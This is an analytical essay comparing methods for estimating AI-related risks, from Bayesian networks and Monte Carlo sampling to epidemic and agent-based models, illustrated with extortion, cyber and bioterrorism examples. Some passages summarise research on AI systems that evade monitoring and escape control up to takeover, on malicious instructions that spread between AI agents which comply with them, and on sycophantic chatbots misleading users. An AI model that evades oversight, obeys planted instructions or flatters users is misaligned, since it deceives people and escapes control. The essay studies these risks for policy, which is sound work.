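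To represent turning the sprinkler on, we delete the network's arrow from rain to sprinkler and set the sprinkler's state to "on". Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also developed the do-calculus, a set of general rules for calculating the effects of such interventions.

For a case closer to AI policy, suppose that skilled gangs make half of the extortion attempts. The strong tool appears in 80% of skilled gangs' attempts and 20% of the others. The chance of a complete success depends on both factors:

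| | Strong tool | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled gang | 15% | 10% |
| Unskilled gang | 5% | 0% |

Records would show a 13% success rate with the strong tool and 2% with the weak one, but most of that gap comes from skilled gangs being more likely to use the strong tool. If the developer withdrew the strong tool, the overall rate would fall from 7.5% to 5%, not to 2%, because the skilled gangs would still be skilled.

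The calculation is right only if the arrows follow real causes. A network with an arrow from success to tool could reproduce the same records exactly, but it would wrongly predict that withdrawing the tool has no effect on success. The modeller cannot determine the arrow's direction from the data alone, and needs either an experiment, such as an uplift study, or an argument about how the attacks work.

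### Translating a fault tree

Analysts can reuse older models when they move to a network. *Comparing fault trees and bayesian networks for dependability analysis* (Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues, 1999) showed that any fault tree can easily be converted into a Bayesian network. Each basic cause becomes a node without parents. Each gate becomes a node whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. The probability that the gate's event occurs is 1 for an AND gate only when all its causes are present, and for an OR gate when at least one is.

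A fake email gets into the firm's network in 20% of attempts, and an attack through outdated software gets in 12.5% of the time. The translated Bayesian network gives the same 30% probability of a break-in as the tree, and it can also be used to work backward from a break-in to its likely cause. After a break-in, the probability that the email worked is 67%, and the probability that the software route worked is 42%. These add up to more than 100% because both routes work in 8% of break-ins. If investigators then confirm that the email worked, the probability for the software drops back to 12.5%, because the email already explains the break-in.

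*Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks* (Bobbio and Portinale, 2001) compares the two methods on a computer with several redundant processors. The network allowed this kind of diagnosis and did not need several restrictive assumptions of fault trees, including some about how components depend on each other. In the extortion case, the modeller could add a node for careless firms with arrows to both routes. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) also describe variables with more than two states and "noisy" gates, in which a cause can be present without producing its effect.

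Engineers have since applied Bayesian networks to accidents that spread. Jackson and colleagues report that Khakzad and colleagues (2013) used them to model domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can grow into a disaster.

### What the tables cost

The number of probabilities a yes/no node needs doubles with each yes/no parent, from two with one parent to four with two and eight with three. It grows faster with finer categories, so three parents with three levels each require 27. Experts have to estimate each probability, and many are for combinations that nobody has seen, such as an unskilled gang with a strong tool attacking a very well-defended firm.

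The noisy-OR gate is a common shortcut. The modeller estimates how likely each cause is to produce the effect on its own, and combines the causes that are present in the same way as an ordinary OR gate:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

With noisy-OR, ten causes need only ten numbers, where a full table would need 1,024. In Meyer's garden example, rain alone wets the grass 80% of the time and the sprinkler alone 90%. Noisy-OR gives 98% for both together, close to the 99% in his table. Noisy-OR fails when causes reinforce each other. If an attack needs both an AI tool and a stolen password, either one alone has a near-zero chance of success, so noisy-OR also gives a near-zero chance for the two together, even though together they might nearly always succeed.

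Some large tables are easy to fill in because most of their entries follow from logic. In one network discussed below, the final node has five parents, so its table has 32 entries, but 30 of these are zero because the catastrophe is impossible unless four conditions all hold. Tables take the most work when every combination is possible and each gives a different probability.

Modellers often simplify a network by giving each node only two states, such as success and failure. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can leave out partial successes, like a break-in that costs a firm $10,000 to clean up. Computation also limits the size of a network, because each added node can double the work of an exact calculation when the nodes are densely connected. *AMTAIR*, Meyer's chapter on his software, puts the practical limit at roughly 30 to 40 moderately connected nodes. Beyond that, modellers estimate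 the result from random samples.

### Feedback and lopsided scenarios

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but many real relationships do. For example, successful attacks lead firms to buy better backups, which make attacks less successful, which may in turn lead firms to relax. The factorisation formula does not work with a loop, because each variable in the loop would be its own ancestor.

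A dynamic Bayesian network partly solves this by repeating the variables for each period. One arrow runs from successful attacks in January to backups in February, and another runs from backups in February to successful attacks in February. Since every arrow points forward in time or stays within a month, there is no loop. If the same rules apply every month, the same set of tables can be used for the whole year.

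Reliability engineers had software for this by the mid-2000s. *DBNet, a tool to convert Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Montani, Portinale and colleagues, 2005) and *RADYBAN* (Bobbio, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues, 2008) both present programs that convert dynamic fault trees, in which the order of failures can matter, into dynamic networks. Dynamic networks are a partial remedy because the modeller has to fix the length of a period and divide quantities such as the number of attempts into a manageable set of levels. They also need more computation as the variables in successive periods become more dependent on one another.

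Networks are also awkward for scenarios in which later steps occur only on some branches. A node for disabling the backups needs a value even for firms the attacker never enters. The modeller can define a hypothetical value, as in the extortion network, or add a "not applicable" state, which makes every later table larger.

A chain event graph avoids this by starting from an event tree. The modeller merges any two points in the tree if the possible futures from each have the same probabilities. Attackers who enter through a fake email and attackers who enter through outdated software begin on separate branches. If both groups have the same chances from then on, the branches join and the modeller estimates the remaining steps once. If the email gives access only to one employee's account, the branches stay apart. The graph shows such differences directly, whereas a Bayesian network has them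 only in its probability tables. But the graph grows with the number of distinct situations, and it can become unreadable even when a Bayesian network would need only a few nodes.

### A proposal for AI thresholds

In a January 2026 paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to define when a cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. They criticize most companies' thresholds as yes/no cut-offs with vague wording, such as "meaningful" assistance, and no clear baseline. They found a few exceptions. The company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and a beta version of OpenAI's framework counted a doubling of operators' productivity, a measure OpenAI later dropped.

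In this proposal, the final node would have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Test results, incident data and expert judgement would inform the nodes that feed into it. Developers could then track how close they were to the threshold and identify the capability whose unexpected advance would bring them closest to it.

The paper illustrates this with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI selects and studies its targets, how far it automates the campaign, how many attacks there are, and defences such as email filters. A diagram connects some of these to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram has no probabilities, so it doesn't yet estimate a risk.

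The evidence they collect suggests starting values for two nodes. In one experiment they cite, automated AI phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional messages. In the same research, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If both rates held everywhere, filtering with Claude would cut the click rate for AI-written messages from 54% to about 1.5%, and the filter would matter far more than the quality of the writing. But the 97.25% comes from a research test, and real attackers would rewrite their messages until some got through, so the figure would need adjusting before it went into a working model.

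Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and that supplying the nodes with data will probably take the most work.

Their comparison with other methods is less convincing. They say that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires historical data, and they count networks' ability to work with scarce data as an advantage. But modellers can also draw Monte Carlo inputs from expert judgement, as Murray and colleagues do, and can run the sampling on top of a network. They also say that representing every node as a probability distribution prevents false precision. A node with a 30% chance of success has a distribution over its two states, but the 30% is still a single number. To show that it might be 10% or 50%, the modeller must also put a range on that table entry.

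### Carlsmith's argument as a network

Three projects have redrawn Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI, and they use the added structure very differently. The first, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk. It builds on an earlier diagram of those disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, according to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

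*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes the project's version of Carlsmith's argument, an interactive diagram with about 150 objects. Its core calculation is still the product of six probabilities. Most of the added structure is there to handle disagreement. Users can enter their own figures, compare them with those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and choose how much weight to give to broader arguments that don't depend on his premises.

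The reviewers disagreed widely. Their median for the overall risk was 9.15%, but a curve that the modellers fitted to the spread of answers implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above 15%. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the curve is better evidence of how much experts disagree than of how large the risk is.

Participants in a workshop on the model found a problem that more sliders would not fix. Carlsmith's third premise says that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Even if that is true, some developers might have built safe systems and be using them for defence, while others might not, so anyone estimating the fourth premise has to average over all these possibilities. Several participants wanted to split the third premise into the chance that someone builds a dangerous system and the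 difficulty of building a safe one. In a network, these could be separate nodes with arrows to the later steps.

TD_Pilditch, whose essay put the risk at 1.68% by 2070, built such a network. It has eleven nodes, five of them without parents, and a program runs it 10,000 times for each year with inputs drawn from ranges. Because all the results come from one set of tables, the network can also produce related estimates, such as a 5.3% risk if someone has built the AI by 2070.

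Multiplying out the essay's central figures gives about 1.6%, close enough to the published result to see what drives it. One common cause in the network is that the people who deploy the AI may not understand the system they put it into. If they don't, the chances of misaligned goals and of escaping human control each rise from 60% to 80%. With this common cause in the model, the chance of both is 47.2%, compared with 46.2% if the two were independent with the same average probabilities. In this case, the dependence that a chain might miss makes almost no difference.

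A more important link connects developers' incentive to use an AI with what they can see about it. If they can see that it has misaligned goals and could escape control, the probability that they have an incentive to use it falls from 80% to 1%. Without this link the estimate would be about 2.9%. Carlsmith's premise about incentives doesn't depend on what developers can see, so the link is a gain from unpacking his argument. But the 1% is a guess, and the author marks such figures as placeholders that experts have not yet examined.

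The network also has an independence problem. One node gives a 65% chance that building the AI is feasible and affordable, and another gives a 65% chance that a design with the dangerous abilities exists. No arrow connects them, so the network gives a 42% chance of both. Yet the 65% in Carlsmith's first premise already covers whether systems with those abilities are possible and affordable. Merging the two nodes into one at 65% would raise the estimate from 1.6% to about 2.4%. A Bayesian network accounts only for the dependencies the modeller thinks to draw, and the rest are as easy to overlook as in a chain.

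The third project tries to reduce the labour. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to extract a network from a written argument, first the variables and arrows and then the probabilities. Carlsmith's report became a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. The software's output needs checking even on small cases. In the garden example, the published results table swaps the overall probabilities of a running sprinkler and of wet grass, as the table's own conditional figures show.

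Meyer illustrates the use of such a network with a rule that developers must certify an AI system as safe before deploying it. He assumes that the rule would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, which lowers the overall risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. Deployment is a necessary step in the argument, so a chain would show much the same proportional fall. The estimated benefit depends on how effective Meyer assumes certification would be, an assumption he bases on rules in other fields.

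He also asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network by hand from a different paper on AI risk. Each took four to six hours. They drew nearly the same main variables and connections, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper says, for example, that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thinks reasonable readers could put anywhere from 40% to 70%. If that were a necessary step towards the harm, using 70% instead of 40% would multiply the overall estimate by 1.75.

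## When does a risk estimate need a simulation of events over time?

Modellers use "simulation" to mean either Monte Carlo sampling, which computes the same formula many times with randomly drawn inputs, or running a process forward month by month, so that what happens in March can change what happens in April. A causal chain or Bayesian network can use Monte Carlo sampling without any change to its structure. Running a process forward needs its own structure, with rules for how the world changes, and those rules are often harder to defend than the probabilities in a chain.

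### Monte Carlo sampling

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes a simulation in which each run draws one value for each part of the scenario, based on the modeller's assumption about how the parts depend on each other, and computes the total outcome. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of outcomes.

Running a simulation more times reduces only the sampling error. In 10,000 runs, an event with a 50% probability will nearly always occur in 49% to 51% of them. If the 50% is a bad guess, a million runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

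The label "Monte Carlo simulation" therefore says nothing about a model's structure. Gomez, in *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, scored an AI system's dangerous capabilities and the measures that protect against them. The model adds up each set of scores with weights to get totals D and R, then converts the difference into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

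risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

Here T is a threshold and k sets how steeply the risk climbs. Gomez drew the scores at random 10,000 times. The median risk was 1 in 60.5 million for the AI models of the time, and 14.5% for a future with more dangerous capabilities and the same safeguards. The formula doesn't model events over time, so this is a scoring rule with randomly sampled scores. The modeller chooses k by hand, and halving it would turn 1 in 60.5 million into about 1 in 7,800. The 10,000 runs don't show this sensitivity because k is the same in all of them.

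*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses a causal chain to assess the risk from AI help with biological weapons. It multiplies the estimated success probabilities of the steps an AI model describes, samples the outcomes, and weights each success by casualty figures based on historical data.

Modellers can also sample from a "bow-tie", which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences. The resulting range can be misleadingly narrow if the program draws the inputs independently. Suppose six separate threats could each lead to loss of control, each with a probability equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Their sum averages 12%. With independent draws, high values offset low ones, and 78% of runs give a total between 10% and 14%. But all six may depend on one unknown, such as how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If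 that unknown makes all six values high or low together, half the runs give 6% and half give 18%.

Monte Carlo sampling can use expert estimates where historical data are missing, although Jackson and colleagues contrast it with Bayesian networks on this point in their January 2026 paper. In FAIR, for example, analysts estimate a distribution for each factor and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo, according to Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 workshop paper.

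Historical data matter for estimating extreme losses. A common shortcut is to fit a triangular distribution to an expert's lowest, most likely and highest figures, which gives zero probability to any loss above the highest figure. When a few enormous events cause most of the damage, the choice of distribution can determine the risk estimate.

### One draw for the year, or one for each attempt

In the extortion example, the criminals may each have their own AI tool, strong or weak, or they may all share one tool of unknown quality. A program represents the first case by sampling the tool's quality separately for each attempt, and the second by sampling it once for the whole year. In code, the only difference is whether the sampling step is inside or outside the loop over attempts.

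| | Tool drawn for each attempt | Tool drawn once for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Chance of at least one success | over 99.99% | 61% |
| Number of successes exceeded in about one year in 20 | 22 | 37 |

The 61% is the average for two kinds of year. In a year with the strong tool, at least one success is almost certain. In a year with the weak tool, which succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or 21%. So a regulator who looks only at the chance of a successful attack will think the shared tool is safer, although it makes a very bad year worse.

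None of this requires a simulation of events over time. A Bayesian network with one node for the shared tool gives the same figures.

### Adding feedback

A risk estimate needs a simulation of events over time when early events change later ones. Halstead and Righetti counted only the first major computer worm in their estimate because it could change later ones.

To see what imitation can do, suppose the criminals make 20 attempts in January and that 6.3% of attempts succeed, the average for the two tools. Each success attracts two newcomers, who start the next month and make one attempt a month from then on:

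next month's attempts = this month's attempts + 2 × this month's successes

Attempts then grow by 12.6% a month. Over the year, feedback raises attempts from 240 to 501, successes from 15.1 to 31.5, and expected harm from $3.0 million to $6.3 million.

Feedback also changes how much a policy reduces harm. In a chain, a policy that halves the success rate halves the harm. With feedback, it also halves the monthly growth to 6.3%, so there are only 343 attempts, 10.8 of them successful, and the harm falls by 66%.

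The rule is invented, and so is the figure of two newcomers. Other rules are just as easy to write down:

| Rule | Attempts | Successes | Fall in harm if the success rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 240 | 15.1 | 50% |
| Each success attracts two newcomers, who try once and leave | 271 | 17.1 | 53% |
| Each success attracts two newcomers, who try every month | 501 | 31.5 | 66% |
| As in the row above, but each success also prompts firms to improve their defences, cutting the success rate by 5% | 425 | 17.2 | 51% |

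If newcomers try once and leave, feedback adds only 13% to the harm, and a modeller could reasonably keep the chain and adjust the number of attempts. If they stay, the chain leaves out half the harm. So the case for a simulation depends on whether the effects of one event accumulate within the period the estimate covers.

The estimate also depends on the length of the period it covers. If the newcomers stay and the rule applies for a second year, that year alone has 131 successes. At some point the region would run out of firms to attack or the police would notice, so a usable model also needs a rule for that.

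With feedback, uncertainty about the strength of a tool that the criminals share also raises the average harm. In the chain, the average stayed at 15.1 whether or not they shared a tool. When newcomers stay, a year with the strong tool has 136 successes and a year with the weak one has 0.2, so the average is 68. Putting the average success rate into a model with this kind of growth gives 31.5, which underestimates the average harm by more than half.

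### System dynamics

The calculation above is a very small system dynamics model. Such models track quantities, called stocks, and the rates at which they grow and shrink. They usually use totals and leave out differences between individuals.

*dynamical models of ai governability*, an undated post from the AI research group EleutherAI, applies the method to loss of control. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to lead to more uncooperative work. Some cooperative work also "leaks", producing uncooperative systems by accident. In the model, developers detect and fix some misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems develop ways to evade detection.

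A stripped-down version shows why the uncooperative share settles at some level. Leave out human labour, and assume that developers fix a constant fraction F of misbehaviour and turn the corrected work into cooperative work. If a fraction L of cooperative work leaks, the uncooperative share settles at:

(1 − F) × L / (F + (1 − F) × L)

With 5% leakage and a fifth of misbehaviour fixed, this gives 17%. If developers fix two fifths, it gives 7%.

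In the full model, the fraction fixed also changes over time. With central estimates for every input, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. It crosses 10%, the post's admittedly arbitrary threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. To stay just under 10%, developers would need to halve the leakage or make detection and repair three to six times more effective. Slightly more pessimistic inputs lead to a complete takeover.

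The post acknowledges that it has only rough proxies for several of the most important rates, including leakage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring. The model also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which isn't true today, and holds safety policy fixed. The post says its results become less informative once the uncooperative share passes 10%. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence that the share would leave the safe region than of where it would end up.

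### Queues of unpatched software

Cybersecurity has better data on timing, because software projects record when someone finds a flaw and when someone fixes it. A queue model treats flaws as jobs waiting for a limited repair staff. If flaws arrive faster than the staff can fix them, the backlog grows without limit.

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) criticize Bayesian networks as "snapshot models of risk", though they acknowledge that some versions include time. Their own model represents whether each software flaw is patched or attacked first. They fitted it to more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and report that it closely reproduced how the number of unpatched flaws changed over time. A few flaws took far longer to patch than the rest, so a backlog could persist long after its original cause had ended.

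They then replayed the recorded flaws with a program that moved repair effort to where it was most needed. In the replay, this cut the average number of unpatched flaws by more than 90% on the same budget. The data include discovery and patching dates, so the fit supports the defenders' side of the model. How fast attackers work, and how much AI speeds them up, are still assumptions.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add feedback among attackers, with each active attacker drawing in others. They count the expected number of times attackers exploit a flaw before someone patches it. That number is finite only if

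attraction rate − exit rate < both the discovery rate and the spare patching rate

The exit rate is the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw once and moves on. The spare patching rate is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new flaws appear. At the baseline, attackers grow at a rate of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The defenders' discovery rate (0.25) and spare patching rate (0.20) both exceed this, and the expected number of exploits is 34.

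In the paper's next case, AI doubles the speed of both sides. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.50, but attackers grow at 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and the expected number becomes infinite. In practice, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate the average.

The result depends heavily on which rates AI doubles. Cosandal and colleagues hold the exit rate at 0.25 to isolate the other effects, but AI would presumably also help each attacker finish sooner. If the exit rate doubles too, the number of attackers grows at a rate of only 0.30, and their formula gives 6.6 exploits, below the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, every rate has doubled, so the same process runs at twice the speed and the answer is 34 again.

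The assumption about attackers' interest matters as much. The paper also has a model in which a flaw attracts fewer newcomers over time, so the expected number of exploits is always finite. With the same baseline rates and a fading rate from another of the paper's examples, this model gives about 1.9 exploits at the baseline and about 1.4 after AI doubles the speed of both sides. AI therefore slightly lowers the expected number of exploits under this assumption but makes it infinite under the other, and both assumptions are plausible.

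*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulates break-ins spreading through a network of 260 systems over 70 time steps. In the simulation, AI finds flaws up to ten times faster than before, and unfixed flaws make it easier for a break-in to spread. The paper tests two defences on a network dominated by a few highly connected systems, with AI finding flaws eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity brings the risk score to 0.66, weakening the links between systems by 60% brings it to 0.83, and doing both brings it to 0.62.

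Faghani nevertheless says in the abstract that, in such networks, separating systems can reduce the spread more than faster repair alone, but the published figures suggest the opposite. The paper's equation for break-ins also lets a system's probability of compromise rise but never fall, so the model leaves out the cleanup of infected machines. Because the inputs are synthetic, Faghani presents the results as a check on the model's behavior, not as a measurement of real risk.

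### Epidemic models

Epidemic models include the limit on growth that the extortion example lacked, because an infection eventually runs out of new hosts. Their central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1. R falls in proportion to the share of individuals who can still be infected, so an outbreak that starts with R = 2 stops growing once half the population is infected or immune.

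*AgentWorm* (2026) studies malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to another. In attack tests, the most resistant AI model complied 40% of the time and a highly compliant one 84%. The paper assumes that each infected agent reaches five others per cycle, so it initially infects an average of 2.0 or 4.2 of them (the starting value of R). It also assumes that operators reset 5% of infected agents per cycle and that reset agents can be reinfected. Under these assumptions, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model.

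The compliance rates come from experiments, but the 5% and the five contacts do not. Under the paper's formula, resetting half of the infected agents per cycle would lower the final share to about 37%, and resetting more than two thirds would end the outbreak. The 95% therefore results mostly from assuming that operators do very little.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead follows an infection through a population of interacting AI agents. The reproduction number, R, drops below 1 as uninfected agents become scarce, and total infections grow roughly in a straight line. Of the agents infected by time step 30, 43% infect no one, while the 20% that infect the most others cause 62% of the later infections. Screening what the most widely read agents share could prevent a disproportionate part of the spread, but a model with only an average R would not show this option.

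A modeller can also treat an epidemic as a single step in a causal chain. Righetti's bioterrorism estimate uses one probability that a release causes an epidemic and one average death toll. This is enough to estimate yearly deaths, but a government deciding how quickly it must distribute a vaccine would need to estimate how the epidemic would develop over time.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model gives each individual its own state and rules, and the overall pattern results from what the individuals do. It can show how much results vary by chance. In the extortion example with newcomers who stay, the average is 31.5 successes a year, but in 27% of simulated years no attempt succeeds in January and the growth starts late. The standard deviation is about 10 successes, compared with about 4 without feedback, so a single year's total is weak evidence about whether the model is right.

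Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, simulates people with limited attention who share a stock of trust. When attention moves to unreliable content, trust declines and accurate information becomes harder to process. Each run ends with reliable information prevailing, misinformation dominating, people splitting into hostile camps, or a mixed result. Whether trust recovers depends mostly on the balance between repair and harm, while separation into camps depends on how strongly people prefer contacts like themselves and how readily they change contacts. These results suggest which policies to study, but they don't give the probability of any of these endings in a real country.

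A simulation can be useful even with only two participants. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who starts out 50% confident in a claim and updates rationally. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never becomes convinced of something false. The more often the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, the more often the user becomes convinced of a falsehood. A chatbot that makes things up without flattering the user also has this effect, but less often. The simulated users make no errors of reasoning, so the simulation is good evidence that sycophancy alone can produce the effect. Estimating how many real users are affected would require data on real conversations.

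Agent-based models are often criticized for making their simulated people too simple. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) replaces hand-written rules with language models that simulate users of varied backgrounds browsing real posts from X. The researchers tested two newsfeed changes that earlier studies had found effective, plus a new one. All three increased the simulated users' engagement with news, and their ranking was the same across backgrounds. The paper recommends using such simulations to narrow down ideas before expensive field trials. Limiting them to this use is sensible because a language model can imitate how people write without reacting to a newsfeed as they do.

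Agents in a simulation can also learn. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained programs to attack and defend a simulated computer network, and the defenders did much worse against a trained attacker than against simpler ones. The researchers used data on an emulated network to design the simulated one, but they did not test whether results in the simulator carry over to the emulated network. Modeling attackers who choose their moves is a problem for every architecture.

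### Accidents caused by wrong or late feedback

Some accidents happen even though every component works as designed. For example, an operator may take the wrong action because a reading is out of date. Safety engineers look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which represents the system as controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to companies that develop advanced AI. The analysts ask how a controller could take an unsafe action despite correct feedback, and how corrupted, delayed or incorrect feedback could lead to one. They also ask how a correct action could fail to arrive or to have the expected effect. The losses they consider range from stolen trade secrets to losing control of the company's own code.

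This procedure yields scenarios, not probabilities, so a modeller who wants a number has to turn the diagram into a simulation with explicit delays. In the extortion example, suppose newcomers stay and the developer of the AI tool can halve the success rate by blocking criminals' accounts. If the developer acts after three months, there are 14.7 successes over the year. If reports of the attacks reach it late and it acts after six months, there are 19.4, which costs firms about $930,000 more. A chain could include the probability that the developer acts, but not when it acts.

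### Different rules that fit the same record

Someone building a simulation usually fits the rules to past events, and several sets of rules may fit equally well. In the table above, the year has an average of 17.1 successes when newcomers try once and leave, and 17.2 when newcomers stay and firms improve their defences. The monthly averages are also nearly the same, at 1.44 and 1.43 successes in December, so a year of incident reports would not be enough to tell the two rules apart.

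The two rules still lead to different policies. If the police stopped all newcomers, harm would fall by 12% under the rule that newcomers try once and leave, and by 34% under the rule that they stay. A record of successful attacks cannot show which figure is right, but a record that included failed attempts could, because the rules imply 271 and 425 attempts. Before fitting such a model, it is worth finding out which observation would distinguish the candidate rules and whether anyone collects it.

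EleutherAI found a similar problem when it ran its model with many different inputs. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same. The post suggests retesting older AI models with newer methods to show how much misbehaviour the original tests missed, and measuring how readily uncooperative behaviour passes from one generation of AI systems to the next. These measurements would narrow the range of plausible inputs, which more simulation runs would not do.

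## How should a model treat attackers who choose their moves?

Criminals who find one way into a firm blocked can try another, whereas strengthening one valve in a reactor doesn't make the other valves fail more often. A model can therefore give each valve a fixed probability of failure, but giving each method of attack a fixed probability can badly misstate how well a defence works against criminals.

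Suppose extortionists can attack a small firm by email or through the account of one of its suppliers. Email attacks succeed 6.3% of the time and supplier attacks 5%. Of 240 attempts a year, 80% go by email. Firms then adopt a defence that halves the success rate of email attacks to 3.15%. The predicted benefit depends on whether the modeller keeps the 80/20 split or assumes that attackers always take the better route:

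| | Success rate before | Success rate after | Harm before | Harm after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep the 80/20 split | 6.04% | 3.52% | $2.9 million | $1.7 million | 42% |
| Attackers always take the better route | 6.3% | 5% | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | 21% |

Attackers' ability to choose can also help the defender. If an attempt costs the criminals $1,000 and the average ransom is $18,000, an email attempt brings in $1,134 on average before the defence, but the best route left afterwards brings in only $900. Criminals who watch their costs would then give up, and the harm would fall to zero. The effect of a defence therefore depends on what attackers want and what else they could do, which the 80/20 split leaves out.

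### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006, according to the National Academies. A presidential directive required such assessments every two years to guide biodefence spending. The contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, ranked 28 biological agents by risk. At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the work and reported in 2008.

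DHS took its method from nuclear safety studies and built a very long event tree. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 report, counts 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through its choice of target and biological agent, to whether anyone detects the release. Attackers decide the outcome at twelve of these stages. Each agent had its own tree, with up to 350 million paths, counting ten levels of casualties at the end. Many paths stop early, for instance because the group fails to produce the agent, so the largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios and another had only 1,184.

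The committee objected mainly that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Experts estimated in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each target and agent. The committee held that these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, not inputs. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they thought, the DHS model's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

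The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. If each further attack after a successful one evades the defenders with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 / (1 − λ). DHS had used 1 + λ / (1 + λ)². When λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but the DHS formula gives 1.25 and a replacement offered by the department's analysts gives 91. Because the program multiplied casualties by this number, its estimate could be about eight times too low or nine times too high. Even the correct formula would have been little use, because the committee expected almost every probability in the tree to change after a first attack.

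Some of the complexity was unnecessary. Experts gave a range for each probability, and the program drew 500 random versions of each agent's tree. The committee showed that using the average of each range would have given the same overall distribution of deaths. For example, a step that is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of success will succeed 30% of the time, the same as a step with a known 30% chance. Using averages works for a single attack whose steps have unrelated uncertainties, but not for estimating how bad a year could be when extortionists all share one AI tool.

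DHS also rescaled its published results so that the average risks of all the agents added up to 1, and it didn't publish the scaling factor. If better detectors and quarantine had cut the deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would have changed. The committee recommended that nobody use the assessment to make decisions until DHS had corrected it. DHS said it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates.

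*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, illustrates the main objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of the World Trade Center and of planes as weapons, so the risk would have looked insignificant. The example is weaker than it looks, because every fully specified path in a large tree has a tiny probability, and the total risk is the sum over all of them. The sound part of the argument is that al-Qaeda chose its target and weapon for the damage they would do, so a path's probability should rise with the damage it offers.

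### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS also used methods based on a much shorter formula, in which threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on defence. One reason is that the three factors may be correlated, which can reverse a ranking of risks. The formula closely resembles the three-term formula for AI risk.

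For example, suppose firm A has a 30% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The formula gives an expected loss of $60,000. Firm B is attacked in half of all years, its defences are down in half of all years, and a successful attack costs $200,000, so the formula gives $50,000. But if attackers probe firm B and strike only when its defences are down, every attack succeeds and the expected loss is $100,000, which makes firm B riskier than firm A.

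As in a causal chain, a modeller can correct the calculation with a conditional probability, here the 100% chance that an attack on firm B succeeds if it occurs. However, that probability depends on when attackers choose to attack, so it may change when the firm's defences change.

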